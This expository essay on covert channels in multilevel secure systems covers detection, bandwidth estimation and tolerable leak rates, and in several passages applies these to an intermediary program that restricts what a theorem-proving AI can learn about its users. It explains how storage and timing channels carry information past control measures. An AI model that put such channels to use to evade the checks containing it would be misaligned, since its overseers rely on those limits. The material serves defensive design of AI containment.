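The Orange Book required formal methods at class A1, but a formal analysis covers only what the specification describes. Honeywell's developers had compared SCOMP's code with its specification thoroughly but informally. A significant amount of the code had no corresponding specification, including code for performance monitoring, debugging and auditing. The developers regarded this code as irrelevant to the security policy, but the National Computer Security Center warned that the code's variables could still serve as storage channels. Formal analysis would miss any such channel, including one in the auditing code, which records suspicious activity. The Center recommended also searching the source code at class B2, although the Orange Book did not require it there.

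Timing channels were harder to search for than storage channels, and in 1992 He and Gligor wrote that the search was still mostly ad hoc. An analyst can find a storage channel in the code by looking for a statement that changes a variable and another that reads it, but no particular statement corresponds to taking longer. Because no program can decide in general whether two branches are equivalent, He and Gligor proposed assuming that the two branches of every "if" statement always take different amounts of time. A timing channel is then possible wherever one process can change a variable that another process's "if" statement or loop tests. The assumption produces false alarms when the branches are equivalent, but He and Gligor preferred false alarms to missed channels.

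They also found that Kemmerer's criteria for timing channels were too narrow, because they require the sender and receiver to have access to the same attribute. A sender can use up a resource that other programs need, so that those programs finish late and the receiver, which is waiting behind them for the processor, starts late. This works even if the receiver never uses the resource, so an analyst who applied the criteria strictly could rule out this channel.

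Source code also doesn't describe the machine it will run on. He and Gligor gave the example of a shared variable that may be in main memory or on a much slower disk. The sender either loads the variable into memory or leaves it on disk, and the receiver measures how long it takes to read. Whether this works depends on the hardware and on how the system manages its memory, so the same code could leak on one computer and not on another. They admitted that their method could not find channels like this, but considered such channels generally difficult to use.

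A demonstration on a busy Multics computer at MIT suggests that some covert channels were not very difficult to find. Multicians, a website about Multics and the people who worked on it, describes how one process sent data by reading or not reading certain pages of a public library file, while another received the data by timing its own reads to see which pages were already in memory. If someone typed "trojan horse" into the first process, the second printed the same words a little later, with an occasional X where it had lost its place. The people involved thought they could send data at comparable speeds using many other resources, including demand for the processor.

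Researchers were still finding new channels in ordinary features decades later. *Sync+Sync* (USENIX Security 2024) describes a channel that uses fsync, a standard call that writes a file's data to permanent storage. The call takes significantly longer when another program is making it at the same time, even if the two programs share no data. The programs compete for parts of the file system's software and for the disk's request queue, so a search limited to shared files would not find the channel.

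### The disk-arm channel

People could not agree on how to classify one of the channels they found. The channel comes from the way a disk drive saves time. The drive's arm moves a head across the tracks, and serving requests in the order they arrive would send the arm back and forth at random. Many systems therefore use an "elevator" method, in which the arm moves in one direction, serving each request as it reaches the right track, and then turns round.

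*System and method for reducing storage channels in disk systems*, a patent by Karger, Mason and colleagues from the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, explains how a Trojan horse can exploit this. A low-level spy process first moves the disk arm to track 55 and waits for it to arrive. The Trojan horse then requests track 53 to send a 0, or track 57 to send a 1, and immediately gives up the processor. Next, the spy requests both track 52 and track 58. If the arm is heading down towards 53, it reaches 52 before turning round, so the request for 52 finishes first and the spy records a 0. If the arm is heading up, the request for 58 finishes first and the spy records a 1.

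The spy needs to know only the order in which its two requests finish, so it doesn't need a clock. Karger and colleagues classed this as a storage channel. But the information is in the position and direction of the disk arm, which the operating system may not record in any variable, and the order depends on which request takes longer. In a very similar disk example, which He and Gligor used as a timing channel, the receiver asks for one track and measures the delay. The UT Austin lecture *Covert Channels II* presents a version of the disk-arm channel and leaves students to decide whether it is a timing channel, a storage channel, neither or both.

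The answer mattered in practice because class B2 developers had to search only for storage channels. If the disk-arm channel counted as a timing channel, a B2 developer could leave it out. The division also made it easier to think that a channel was gone when only one way of using it had been removed. For example, a developer might try to close a disk-space channel by no longer telling the receiver that the disk is full. He and Gligor noted that the request may still take a different amount of time when the disk is full, so the Trojan horse can keep sending through the same resource.

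Wray (1992), one of the inventors named on the Digital patent, questioned the two categories and proposed a model that allows for channels with features of both. He gave a method for constructing all the channels in a system that have timing characteristics, and argued that this method and Kemmerer's matrix could together construct every channel in a computer system. Even if they can, an analyst could fail to carry them out fully. For example, someone filling in a matrix from a list of the operating system's variables would have to think of adding the direction of the disk arm.

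### Channels that are not on the list

The later steps of the Orange Book procedure all start from the list that the search produces, so a limit on leakage applies only to the channels on that list. Suppose a developer finds fourteen channels and slows each to 1 bit per second. Even if a Trojan horse uses them all at once, they can leak no more than 14 bits per second. But a fifteenth channel that nobody found might carry 1,000 bits per second, and the developer would have no reason to slow it or monitor it.

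The software around a restricted AI is much smaller than an operating system, so its developers could probably make a good list of its channels. They could build a shared resource matrix for the operations that submit a problem, queue it and return a proof. An Orange Book analyst could drop a channel from the list if the sender and receiver had no workable way to take turns. But the AI's developers should drop a channel only if information can't flow through it at all, because a mathematician can give something away by accident, without coordinating with the AI.

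The text of a query is much harder to search, because no specification lists what a reader could infer from it. An auditor might think of notation and spelling but miss the order in which an author introduces definitions. For this part of the input, the developers would do better to prove that what the intermediary program passes to the AI, and when, depends only on the formal statement of the theorem. If they can prove this, nothing else about the author's wording can reach the AI, including habits that nobody thought to list. The proof would have to cover the program that actually runs, or it would have the same gaps as SCOMP's.

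## Estimating how many bits a channel can carry

Once developers had a list of covert channels, they had to work out the maximum rate at which each could leak information. This rate depends on the hardware, the operations the sender and receiver use, and other activity on the machine.

Millen showed in *Covert Channel Capacity* how much the other users can matter. His example is a machine with a single switch, which flips whenever any user enters a command. The receiver looks at the switch now and then to find out whether the sender has entered an odd or an even number of commands since the last look. If the receiver knows how many commands everyone else has entered, each look gives it one bit. If the others' total is as likely to be odd as even and the receiver can't tell which, the switch reveals nothing about the sender. Let q be the probability that the others' total is even. The capacity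 in bits per look is then

C = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This comes to 1 when q is 0 or 1, about 0.53 when q is 0.9, and 0 when q is one half. The same machine can therefore look harmless or leaky, depending on what the analyst assumes about people who aren't involved in the leak.

### Conditions that favour the leak

The National Computer Security Center settled the matter by telling developers to assume the worst:

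- the channel has no noise, so every bit arrives as sent;
- no processes are running except the sender and the receiver;
- the sender and receiver lose no time in synchronizing; and
- they use the fastest operations that will work.

Other processes can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but a developer can't rely on them, because a customer may run the same operating system on a workstation with one user. A determined sender can also work around noise with a suitable code, although such codes lower the rate. Multicians reports that after the demonstration on the busy MIT machine, one participant called noise irrelevant because of such codes, which is a slight overstatement. An analyst can't predict how long synchronization will take, because the sender and receiver agree on a method in private.

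A bandwidth estimate has to use the fastest operation that works for the channel. The Xenix call chsize, for example, changes the length of a file. *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (Shieh, 1999) lists its running time as 0.4 milliseconds for lengthening a file and 420 milliseconds for shortening one. Only shortening a file frees disk space. A developer who used the 0.4 figure for a channel that signals through the amount of free space would overestimate the speed of freeing space by a factor of about a thousand, and might then slow the system down unnecessarily.

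Each bit also takes at least two process switches, in which the processor passes from the sender to the receiver and back. The Center wanted developers to measure the switch time many times, perhaps a hundred thousand, and keep the smallest value. Developers also had to record the machine's configuration so that evaluators could reproduce the results. The amount of memory matters because a machine with less memory spends more time moving data to and from the disk.

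Shieh measured rates lower than the estimated maximums and attributed the difference to other users' load and to noise. Some channels that work by exhausting a resource could not be tested with a real message, because using up the resource slowed the machine so much that nothing could get through within a second.

### Counting the possible messages

If every bit takes 20 milliseconds to send, the channel carries 50 bits per second. But a 1 often takes longer to send than a 0, and a sender can then raise the rate by using a code with more 0s. The maximum rate is the rate with the best possible code.

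An auditor finds how many bits a channel can carry by counting how many different messages fit into a given time. In *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996) give a simple case in which two processes at different security levels share a server. Every job takes one unit of time, and the server alternates between the levels. The low process submits a job and gets it back after one unit if the high process has submitted nothing, or after two units if it has. The high process can therefore send a 0 in one unit by submitting nothing, or a 1 in two units by submitting a job.

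Let N(t) be the number of different messages that last exactly t units. Each of them starts either with a 0, which leaves t − 1 units for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves t − 2. So

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, so there are 8 messages of length 5, 89 of length 10 and 10,946 of length 20. Choosing one of N(t) messages conveys log₂ N(t) bits, so the capacity is the limit of log₂ N(t) / t as t grows. Fibonacci numbers grow at each step by a factor that approaches (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.694 bits per unit. A sender who used 0s and 1s equally often would average 1.5 units per bit, or only 0.667 bits per unit. To reach capacity, the sender has to make about 62% of the signals 0s.

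In 1989 Millen applied this kind of counting, which comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, to covert channels in general. The time a signal takes often depends on how the previous one left things. If a table is already full, for example, the sender doesn't have to fill it again. For most channels of practical interest it is enough to distinguish two states, since the state depends only on the last bit sent. That gives four possible steps, each with its own duration:

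- a, for a signal that starts and ends in state 1;
- b, for one that goes from state 1 to state 2;
- c, for one that goes from state 2 to state 1; and
- d, for one that starts and ends in state 2.

Let N₁(t) and N₂(t) be the numbers of messages of length t that begin in each state. Sorting the messages by their first signal, as before, gives

N₁(t) = N₁(t − a) + N₂(t − b)

N₂(t) = N₁(t − c) + N₂(t − d).

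For long messages both numbers grow exponentially, so we can write N₁(t) = A₁x^t and N₂(t) = A₂x^t, where x is the growth factor per unit of time. Substituting these and dividing by x^t gives

A₁(1 − x^−a) = A₂ x^−b

A₂(1 − x^−d) = A₁ x^−c.

Multiplying the two equations together removes A₁ and A₂:

(1 − x^−a)(1 − x^−d) = x^−(b + c).

The capacity is log₂ x, where x is the equation's largest solution. To calculate it, a developer needs only the four durations and a numerical solver.

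### The inode-table channel

The Center estimated the capacity of two channels in Secure Xenix, using timings from an IBM PS/2. One channel depends on the inode table, which records each file in use. When the table is full, nobody can open another file. The sender fills the last place to signal a 1 or leaves it free to signal a 0, and the receiver reads the bit by trying to open a file.

Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds, closing one takes 0.2, and a process switch takes 3. Every signal needs two switches, which together take 6 milliseconds.

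| Table before | Bit sent | Steps besides the two switches | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | Receiver tries to open a file and fails | 18 ms |
| Full | 0 | Sender closes a file; receiver opens one and closes it | 18.4 ms |
| Not full | 0 | Receiver opens a file and closes it | 18.2 ms |
| Not full | 1 | Sender opens a file; receiver tries to open one and fails | 30 ms |

With the full table as state 1, the equation becomes

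(1 − x^−18)(1 − x^−18.2) = x^−48.4.

The solution is x ≈ 1.03356, and log₂ x is about 0.0476 bits per millisecond, or 47.6 bits per second, which is roughly six characters of ordinary text per second.

There is also a quicker, informal method, which Tsai and Gligor published in 1988. It divides one bit by the average time per signal:

B = 1 / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs).

Tr is the average time the receiver takes to read a signal and prepare for the next, Ts is the average time the sender takes to set one, and Tcs is the time for a process switch. For the inode table these are 12.1, 3.05 and 3 milliseconds. With two process switches per bit, the total is 21.15 milliseconds, or 47.3 bits per second. The formula assumes that 0s and 1s are equally common. A better code would barely increase the rate here, since three of the four steps take almost the same time.

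### A maximum that was too low

The Center's other example is the upgraded-directory channel, in which the sender puts a file in a directory to stop the receiver from deleting the directory. The informal formula gives 0.572 bits per second, while the Center's figure by Millen's method is 0.512. These can't both be right, because Millen's method is supposed to give the highest rate that any code can achieve, and a sender could achieve the informal rate under the same ideal conditions by sending 0s and 1s at random in equal numbers.

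The Center printed the times, so anyone can redo the sum. A failed deletion takes 3,020 milliseconds and a successful one 180, after which the receiver needs 260 to create the directory again. Adding a file takes the sender 30 and removing it takes 22. With the two process switches, a 1 takes 3,026 milliseconds if the directory already has a file in it and 3,056 if it doesn't. A 0 takes 468 or 446. The equation is

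(1 − x^−3026)(1 − x^−446) = x^−3524.

Its solution is x ≈ 1.000516, and the Center's diagram of the channel shows both the equation and this solution. The mistake is in the last step, where the base-2 logarithm of x should give 0.744 bits per second, not the printed 0.512. Somebody probably used the natural logarithm instead, although that gives 0.516, which doesn't quite match the printed figure.

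| Channel | Informal formula | Millen's method, as printed | Millen's method, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inode table | 47.3 bits/s | 47.6 bits/s | 47.6 bits/s |
| Upgraded directory | 0.572 bits/s | 0.512 bits/s | 0.744 bits/s |

The corrected capacity is 30% higher than the informal figure because a 1 takes six or seven times as long to send as a 0. A sender using the best code would send a 0 about four-fifths of the time. The Center explained that Millen's method gives higher results when the two times differ a lot, but its own example seemed to show the reverse.

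A failed deletion takes much longer than a successful one, which may seem odd. The Center probably didn't swap the two times by accident, because Shieh's table lists the same times, with the longer one for directories that are not empty. The delay might be deliberate, since developers sometimes slowed a channel by adding a pause before an error message. If the times were swapped, the capacity would be about 0.94 bits per second. The informal formula would still give 0.572, because it uses only their average.

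The error would not have changed how this channel was treated, since either figure is below the Orange Book's guideline of 1 bit per second. But using natural logarithms makes every capacity about 31% too small, so a channel that carried 1.4 bits per second would have appeared to carry 0.97. The diagram for the inode table also has an extra zero in its solution, printed as 1.003356346, although the final rate is correct. A reader who started from the printed solution would get 4.8 bits per second, a tenth of the true figure.

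These mistakes appear in an official handbook written to teach the method, and its acknowledgements credit Millen with significant technical input on bandwidth estimation. In his later history of the field, Millen joked that the habit of measuring "bandwidth", properly a quantity in hertz, in bits per second gave some idea of how rigorous the process was. A simple safeguard is to compare every claimed maximum with the speed of one concrete scheme. Here we can see the error from that comparison without solving an equation.

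The inputs also need checking. The Center used 12 milliseconds for both successful and failed attempts to open a file, though it noted elsewhere that failed attempts are always faster. The true capacity of the inode-table channel was therefore probably a little higher than 47.6 bits per second.

### Several bits in one signal

Both methods, as the Center applied them, treat each signal as a single 0 or 1. Shieh pointed out that some channels allow many more values. For example, UNIX gives every new process a number, usually one higher than the last. A sender can create anywhere from zero to seven processes, which gives eight possible values, or 3 bits per signal. The receiver creates one process before and one after, then compares their numbers to find out how many the sender created.

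Larger numbers take longer to send, so there is a best number of bits to send at once. Suppose each signal takes a fixed time R for switching and reading, plus a time T for each process the sender creates. Sending n bits at once takes up to (2^n − 1)T + R, while sending them singly takes about n(T/2 + R). If R is 50 times T, sending four or five bits at once is about three times as fast as sending them singly. Sending ten at once would be slower than sending them singly, because the sender might have to create more than a thousand processes. Moskowitz and colleagues likewise note that extra symbols can greatly increase the capacity of a noiseless timing channel.

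A developer who measured only the one-bit version of such a channel would underestimate its capacity, even with cautious assumptions about noise and other users. The error would be much larger with a restricted AI, because each query can be any of an enormous number of possible texts.

### Channels used together

The sender and receiver can use several channels together, which the Center called aggregation. It described two forms. In serial aggregation, the sender sets several variables before handing over to the receiver, which spreads the time taken by process switches over more bits. In parallel aggregation, several pairs of senders and receivers work at once on different processors.

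Serial aggregation can raise the rate of the inode-table channel. A signal takes 21.15 milliseconds on average, of which 6 are for switching. If the sender had two such tables and set both before each switch, it could send 2 bits in 36.3 milliseconds, or 55 bits per second. With more tables, the rate would approach 66 bits per second, the figure for a machine that switches instantly. Parallel use has no such ceiling because the rates of the separate pairs add up.

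The Orange Book's requirements and guideline rates applied to each channel separately, so a system with fifty channels of 1 bit per second each could meet every guideline. The Center recommended that developers also consider the channels' combined capacity, but acknowledged that no requirement supported this advice.

Adding up the separate rates can also give the wrong total. In Xenix, the call that creates a file checks three resources in turn and stops at the first problem, so the caller gets either success or one of three error messages. If the sender controls all three resources, a single call conveys log₂ 4 = 2 bits rather than 3. Shieh calls such channels dependent, because the receiver can learn about a later resource only if the earlier ones were available. If every signal takes the same time, the three channels together are only twice as fast as one.

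A sum that is too high is at least safe, but Browne (1994), in *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, constructed a case where the sum is too low. His imaginary system has two secret inputs and three public outputs, each either 0 or 1, and produces new outputs at every clock tick. Whatever the inputs are, any single output is 0 half the time, and any two outputs show each of their four combinations a quarter of the time. An analyst who examines the outputs singly or in pairs will correctly find that each of these channels has zero capacity.

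All three outputs together do leak. What gives the inputs away is whether the number of 1s among the outputs is odd:

| Secret inputs | Chance that the number of 1s in the outputs is odd |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 79% |
| 0 and 1 | 28% |
| 1 and 0 | 75% |
| 1 and 1 | 88% |

A sender who switches between the second and fourth rows can transmit about 0.29 bits per tick. Simple addition would have given zero.

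Browne used the example to separate two problems, finding enough channels and working out what they carry together. He imagined one analyst with a long list that includes some pairs of outputs but never the second output, and another with a short list that covers each of the three outputs singly. Each channel on either list has zero capacity by itself, but only the short list is complete in Browne's sense, because someone watching all its channels sees everything that leaks.

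Adding capacities gives a safe upper limit if each channel has its own input and independent noise. The total of 14 bits per second for fourteen slowed channels, given in the discussion of searching, depends on that assumption. The noise in Browne's three outputs is not independent, because it is arranged to cancel out when somebody looks at all three. That system is artificial, but clues about people often combine in a similar way. The hour a query arrives and the notation it uses may each reveal little about its author, but together point to one department in one country. An auditor who tested each clue separately and added the results could miss this.

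### Leaks that happen once

The Center called channels transient if they pass a fixed amount of information and then stop working. Millen's formula gives them a capacity of zero, since the number of possible messages stops growing while t keeps increasing. The Center said developers must still analyse transient channels that can leak a large volume of data, although it noted that their zero capacity makes them seem irrelevant.

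Other definitions leave out one-off leaks. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* requires that a covert channel be able to carry a message of any length, and gives an example of a system in which one user's action affects another user only once. That system fails the noninterference test but has no covert channel by the paper's definition. Millen took a similar view in an interview with MIRI, an AI safety research institute. He said people really want to know whether someone can set up a recurrent channel that yields a large or unlimited amount of information.

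Judging a channel by its bits per second makes sense for a Trojan horse built to copy a whole archive, but it suits a restricted AI less well. Suppose a user mistakenly pastes a page of 2,000 characters about a colleague into a query. At 8 bits per character, the page holds at most 16,000 bits. Averaged over a year, that is about 0.0005 bits per second, far below any rate the Orange Book treats as a concern, yet the AI now has a page of information about the colleague. An audit of such a system therefore has to record the total number of bits that can get through as well as the rate. Capacity is also a doubtful measure when the secret is short, as a later section explains.

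### When the receiver can answer

The discussion so far has covered only information moving from the sender to the receiver. In a multilevel system, the receiver can usually reply openly, report which bits arrived and ask the sender to resend the rest.

Feedback from the receiver to the sender doesn't always raise a channel's capacity. Shannon showed in *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956) that it leaves the ordinary capacity of a memoryless channel unchanged. A channel is memoryless if the chance that a given input produces a given output doesn't depend on earlier uses. From each use of such a channel, the receiver can learn at most C bits about the current input, however the sender chose it. The sender learns from feedback only what the receiver already has, so n uses still convey at most nC bits.

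Shannon found that feedback can increase the rate at which a channel carries bits when no errors are allowed. Ordinary capacity allows a small chance of error, which the sender can make as small as it likes by using longer codes. Feedback can also let the sender use a simple code, since the receiver only has to detect an error and ask for a repeat.

The result depends on the channel staying the same over time. The version in the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explicitly requires the channel to be "stationary" as well as memoryless. Feedback may increase the capacity of a channel with memory. *The Capacity of the Gaussian Channel with Feedback* (1970) proves that feedback can at most double the capacity of one standard type, in which the noise at one moment is related to the noise at the next. Alajaji and Fuja (1994) found a class of channels with memory that gain nothing from feedback,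 although some of them can gain when certain inputs use more of the sender's resources than others.

A theorem prover's output changes the channel, as the earlier example of an unclear proof shows. At first, a mathematician's queries may be unrelated to whether she knows a certain technique. Once the AI returns a proof that uses the technique without explanation, her next query depends on whether she knows it. Shannon's condition that the channel stay the same therefore fails, and a leak rate estimated from her earlier queries would be too low.

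A model with traffic in both directions would be more realistic. Shannon (1961) studied such two-way channels, but his result about which pairs of rates are achievable also assumes a channel without memory. Any of these models would be hard to fit to a person reading proofs.

The developers can still get a reliable upper limit by counting everything the AI could receive. Suppose an intermediary program ensures that each query, including its time of arrival, is one of at most K possibilities. Then n queries convey at most n log₂ K bits, whatever the AI says in between and however its users react. For the eight arrival slots in the earlier example, the limit is 3 bits a day. The 0.19 bits that a user's ordinary habits revealed on a single day could rise if the AI's answers affect when she writes, though never above 3.

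## Setting a tolerable limit

A bandwidth estimate shows how fast a channel can leak, but somebody still has to decide how fast is too fast. The Defense Department gave its answer in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a short section towards the back of the Orange Book, which contains three figures:

- A channel that can carry more than 100 bits per second has a "high" bandwidth, and a multilevel system should not contain one.
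- A channel that can carry less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings.
- Wherever possible, the system should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second, or one bit in ten seconds.

The department chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It did not consider a computer secure if it could leak secrets as fast as a common device normally produced output. According to Millen, that device was the ASR-33 teletype.

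The department chose the figure of 1 bit per second because every multilevel system had some slow channels deeply ingrained in its design, and slowing them further would often slow the machine for legitimate users. Some systems could not even get all their channels below 1 bit per second and still perform acceptably. For these the department relied on auditing, which it believed would let administrators detect and respond to a serious leak without affecting performance. It did not explain why audits should start at 0.1 bits per second.

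So the figures reflect the speed of a teletype and what was practical for developers, which have little to do with the harm a leak might cause.

The Orange Book's limits on covert channels were also only guidelines. The Department of Defense made the book mandatory for its own evaluations but described the section on covert channels as guidance to developers. Millen recalls that there were "never any requirements, just guidelines", which kept growing and changing. Even specialists could get this wrong. Proctor and Neumann wrote that a class B2 design must avoid all storage channels above 1 bit per second, but class B2 set no maximum rate.

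### A year at each rate

Limiting the rate of a leak does not limit the total amount leaked. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a channel that runs continuously can carry the following amounts in a year.

| Rate | Total in a year | Equivalent in pages of 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 3.2 million bits | about 200 |
| 1 bit per second | 32 million bits | about 2,000 |
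| 100 bits per second | 3.2 billion bits | about 200,000 |

The page counts assume 8 bits per character, and a Trojan horse that compressed the text first could send several times as much. But few Trojan horses would run all year without interruption.

Even the lowest figure allows a lot of damage. Under the guideline, a channel just below 0.1 bits per second did not need auditing, so it could leak almost 200 pages a year without a trace in the logs. A sender using fifty channels at once, each just under 1 bit per second, could leak nearly 100,000 pages a year.

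The alternative is a total allowance, a cap on all the bits a receiver may gain over a stated period. The Orange Book set no such cap, and the manufacturer of an operating system could hardly have promised one, because a channel left in the system works for as long as the machine runs. To enforce the cap, the system would have to count the bits as they leaked and close the channel when the allowance ran out, and a manufacturer that could close the channel would probably have done so at the start. An allowance is more realistic for a restricted AI, because an intermediary program can count the AI's queries and stop delivering them when the allowance runs out.

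### Limits for a particular site

In 1993 the National Computer Security Center restated the guideline with letters in place of numbers. A channel with a bandwidth below a lower limit b is acceptable. If a storage channel exceeds b, the system should be able to audit it and administrators should do so. If the system can't audit it, the developer should document its bandwidth. A channel that exceeds an upper limit B is a significant threat, and developers should remove it or slow it to B wherever possible.

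The Orange Book's figures correspond to b = 0.1 and B = 1. The Center admitted that no specific policy justified either value and could offer only the arguments about performance and terminal speed. It told readers to ask for the current policy in case its own account was out of date. It also read the old guideline more strictly than the wording required, advising developers to eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second where they could, although the guideline called only for the ability to audit them.

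The Center thought that b and B should come from a threat analysis at the site where the system would run, and it gave two examples. In the first, a site processes classified satellite images of crops. Each image is 512 by 512 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, and an application uses up to 10,000 images. The system has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate that the Orange Book called high. One image contains

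512 × 512 × 8 = 2,097,152 bits,

so it takes about 200 seconds to leak. In an hour a Trojan horse could send about 18 images, which is less than 0.2% of the collection. The Center considered this threat negligible. It also thought that an audit would very probably catch a channel that had to run for so long, so b could be 10,000 bits per second or even higher.

The second site generates 64-bit encryption keys, each of which lasts for a login session of about eight hours. The keys are in readable form while programs use them. A channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a key in

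64 / 0.1 = 640 seconds,

or just under 11 minutes, and the spy can then use it for the rest of the session. An audit might well miss such a short transmission. To make the leak take the full eight hours, the rate has to be no more than

64 / 28,800 ≈ 0.0022 bits per second,

and the Center suggested setting B at 0.002. The tolerable rates at these two sites differ by a factor of five million, although both might have bought the same operating system.

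Both examples depend on assumptions about what the spy wants. The satellite calculation treats the harm as proportional to the number of images, which may be fair for pictures of fields. But a single important image can leak in three and a half minutes, and the entire collection would take only about 24 days. The Center recognized a version of this problem, noting that information about where the images came from might have a higher classification and that trusted software might have to process it separately.

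The limit for the key is too high, because a spy does not need all 64 bits. At 0.002 bits per second, half the key arrives in about four and a half hours. That leaves 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities for the other half. If the spy has an encrypted message to test guesses on and can try a million keys per second, trying them all takes another 72 minutes. The spy then has the key with more than two hours of the session left. A safe limit must account for what the receiver can work out from part of the secret, so it must be lower than the length of the secret divided by its lifetime.

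The tolerable rate also depends on who could receive the leaked data. The Center thought that channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable on a class B2 system that held only Top Secret and Secret data, as long as nothing could leak below Secret. Every possible recipient on such a system already has a Secret clearance. The same rate might be unacceptable on a class A1 system with a wider range of users.

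The threat also depends on how easily a spy can use the channel. Channels that use processor scheduling could reach 5 to 300 bits per second on the fast workstations of 1993. But a spy has little control over the scheduler, and other programs add noise. The Center therefore judged that a spy would be more likely to use the upgraded-directory channel, which has no noise. It added that a spy might still prefer a noisy channel, because auditors have more trouble recognizing a noisy signal.

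All this makes a site-specific limit more sensible than a universal one, but it leaves the site's accreditor with a difficult judgement. The accreditor has to know what the secrets are, how long they matter and how a thief would use them. A manufacturer can help by making the delays in its system adjustable, as the Center recommended. Otherwise, an accreditor who wants a lower limit than the one the manufacturer built in can't do much to get it.

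### The case against tolerating slow leaks

Proctor and Neumann disputed the idea of an acceptable leakage rate. They doubted that many security officers worried about how quickly secrets leaked rather than whether they leaked at all. In their view, slowing a channel only makes a spy wait longer for answers than a legitimate user does.

Their examples involve a spy who wants the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a channel appears to carry one bit per second, but noise reduces the usable information to a millionth of a bit per second, the answer still arrives in just under twelve days.

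In another example, the channel carries one signal every 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and a quarter of the signals are wrong. The Trojan horse sends the same answer repeatedly, and the spy believes whichever version arrives more often. It takes 19 repetitions for the majority to be right 99% of the time, so the spy has to wait about five hours. The channel's capacity is roughly 0.0002 bits per second, about five hundred times lower than the Orange Book's threshold for auditing.

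These examples work because all the harm comes with a single bit. The satellite example works because each extra image adds only a little harm. Whether a slow leak is tolerable therefore depends on the secret, and Proctor and Neumann accepted that some sites could live with one:

- At some sites every user has clearance for all the data, so a spy can simply read it.
- At others, qualified people have checked every program for Trojan horses. This is so expensive that it probably suits only a modest application on a machine with no other software.
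- Tactical data may stop being secret before a slow channel can deliver it.
- If the owner can put a price on the data, exploiting the channel may cost a thief more than the data is worth.

They did not think the last exception could apply to national security, and called assigning prices there "foolish and perhaps illegal". For most multilevel installations, they wanted designers to avoid covert channels altogether, mainly by running each processor at a single level and sharing only devices such as disks. They suspected the tolerance of 1 bit per second was just a concession to the poor state of the art. They also feared that such standards gave developers an excuse to leave in flaws they could have avoided.

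### The price of removing every channel

The usual reply is that a system with no covert channels would cost too much or do too little. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, made this case in *Covert Channels*, though they were not answering Proctor and Neumann directly. They argued that many practical systems can never remove all their covert channels, because the features that make a system reliable also create such channels.

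One of their examples is a payroll database. A low-level program has a high-level one calculate an employee's pay from the hours worked, then resets the hours to zero for the new week. The reset must not happen before the payroll program has read the hours, so ordinary software waits for a message that the calculation is finished. On a multilevel system this message is a timing channel, because a Trojan horse in the payroll program can control its timing.

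Other researchers had proposed a way to remove the channel. A filter immediately answers the low-level program with an empty message, whatever happens at the high level. The system also keeps old copies of the hours so that the payroll program can read the right figure after the reset. But the empty message doesn't show whether the request arrived, so nothing prompts the low-level program to resend a lost request. Storage is also limited, so the system may delete the old copy of the hours before the payroll program reads it. Either way, an employee may not get the right pay.

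A second example quantifies the tradeoff. Fifteen database users at various security levels must all approve an update before it goes through. If anyone refuses, the system tells the low-level user who proposed the update only that it failed. A high-level user can therefore signal a 1 by refusing and a 0 by approving. If nobody else ever refuses, this carries one bit per attempt. The system can add noise to the signal by making users refuse at random. Moskowitz and Kang's model gives the following results.

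| Chance that each user refuses | Capacity in bits per attempt | Average attempts before an honest update succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |

Cutting the leak by 97% this way makes every honest user try 28 times, and the channel still exists. The method is an unusually crude way to add noise, so other remedies may burden users less. Still, the example shows why a developer might want permission to stop once the leak falls to a tolerable rate.

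The two sides disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Proctor and Neumann admitted that a practical multilevel system apparently could not send data upwards reliably without a covert channel, which is the difficulty in the payroll example. They therefore disagreed with Moskowitz and Kang partly about whether a system can be useful without reliable upward transfer. According to Millen, nobody ever built the system Proctor and Neumann proposed, so their claim that it would be practical remains untested.

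Proctor and Neumann also conceded that no design could provide legitimate automated downgrading and still avoid all covert channels, because other information may leak out with the data that somebody meant to release. This concession matters more for a restricted AI, since every query to one is a downgrade. Even the strongest opponents of tolerance would therefore probably have to accept some leakage into such a system or stop people from querying it.

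### Short messages

Moskowitz and Kang defended the existence of covert channels but agreed that a low capacity does not make a channel safe. They gave an example in which the capacity is zero. The channel sends its first bit in 1 tick of the clock, its second in 2 ticks, its third in 4, and so on, doubling each time. There is no noise, so every bit arrives correctly. Sending n bits takes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks.

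The average rate over the first n bits is n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick. This approaches zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. But the first 4 bits take only 15 ticks. At one tick per second, the channel takes about 194 days to deliver 24 bits, which are enough to pick out one item from a list of nearly 17 million.

Transient channels have the same problem. A channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that could deliver the Center's 64-bit key in that first tick.

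Capacity describes the rate for very long messages, so a channel with low capacity can still leak a short secret. Millen observed that an organisation's most valuable information is probably a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in less than nine minutes at the guideline rate of 1 bit per second.

To deal with short secrets, Moskowitz and Kang proposed what they called the small message criterion. A site would state how much it is willing to tolerate in terms of three quantities:

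- the length of the message, in bits;
- the time it takes to get out; and
- its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives.

A site might require that no spy can learn one bit with 95% accuracy within a day. Proctor and Neumann's noisy channel would break this rule, since it delivers an answer with 99% accuracy in about five hours, yet it would pass every test in the Orange Book's guideline. The site with the encryption keys could require that no message of, for example, 20 bits gets out within eight hours. This would be stricter than the Center's limit and would leave the spy with at least 44 bits to guess.

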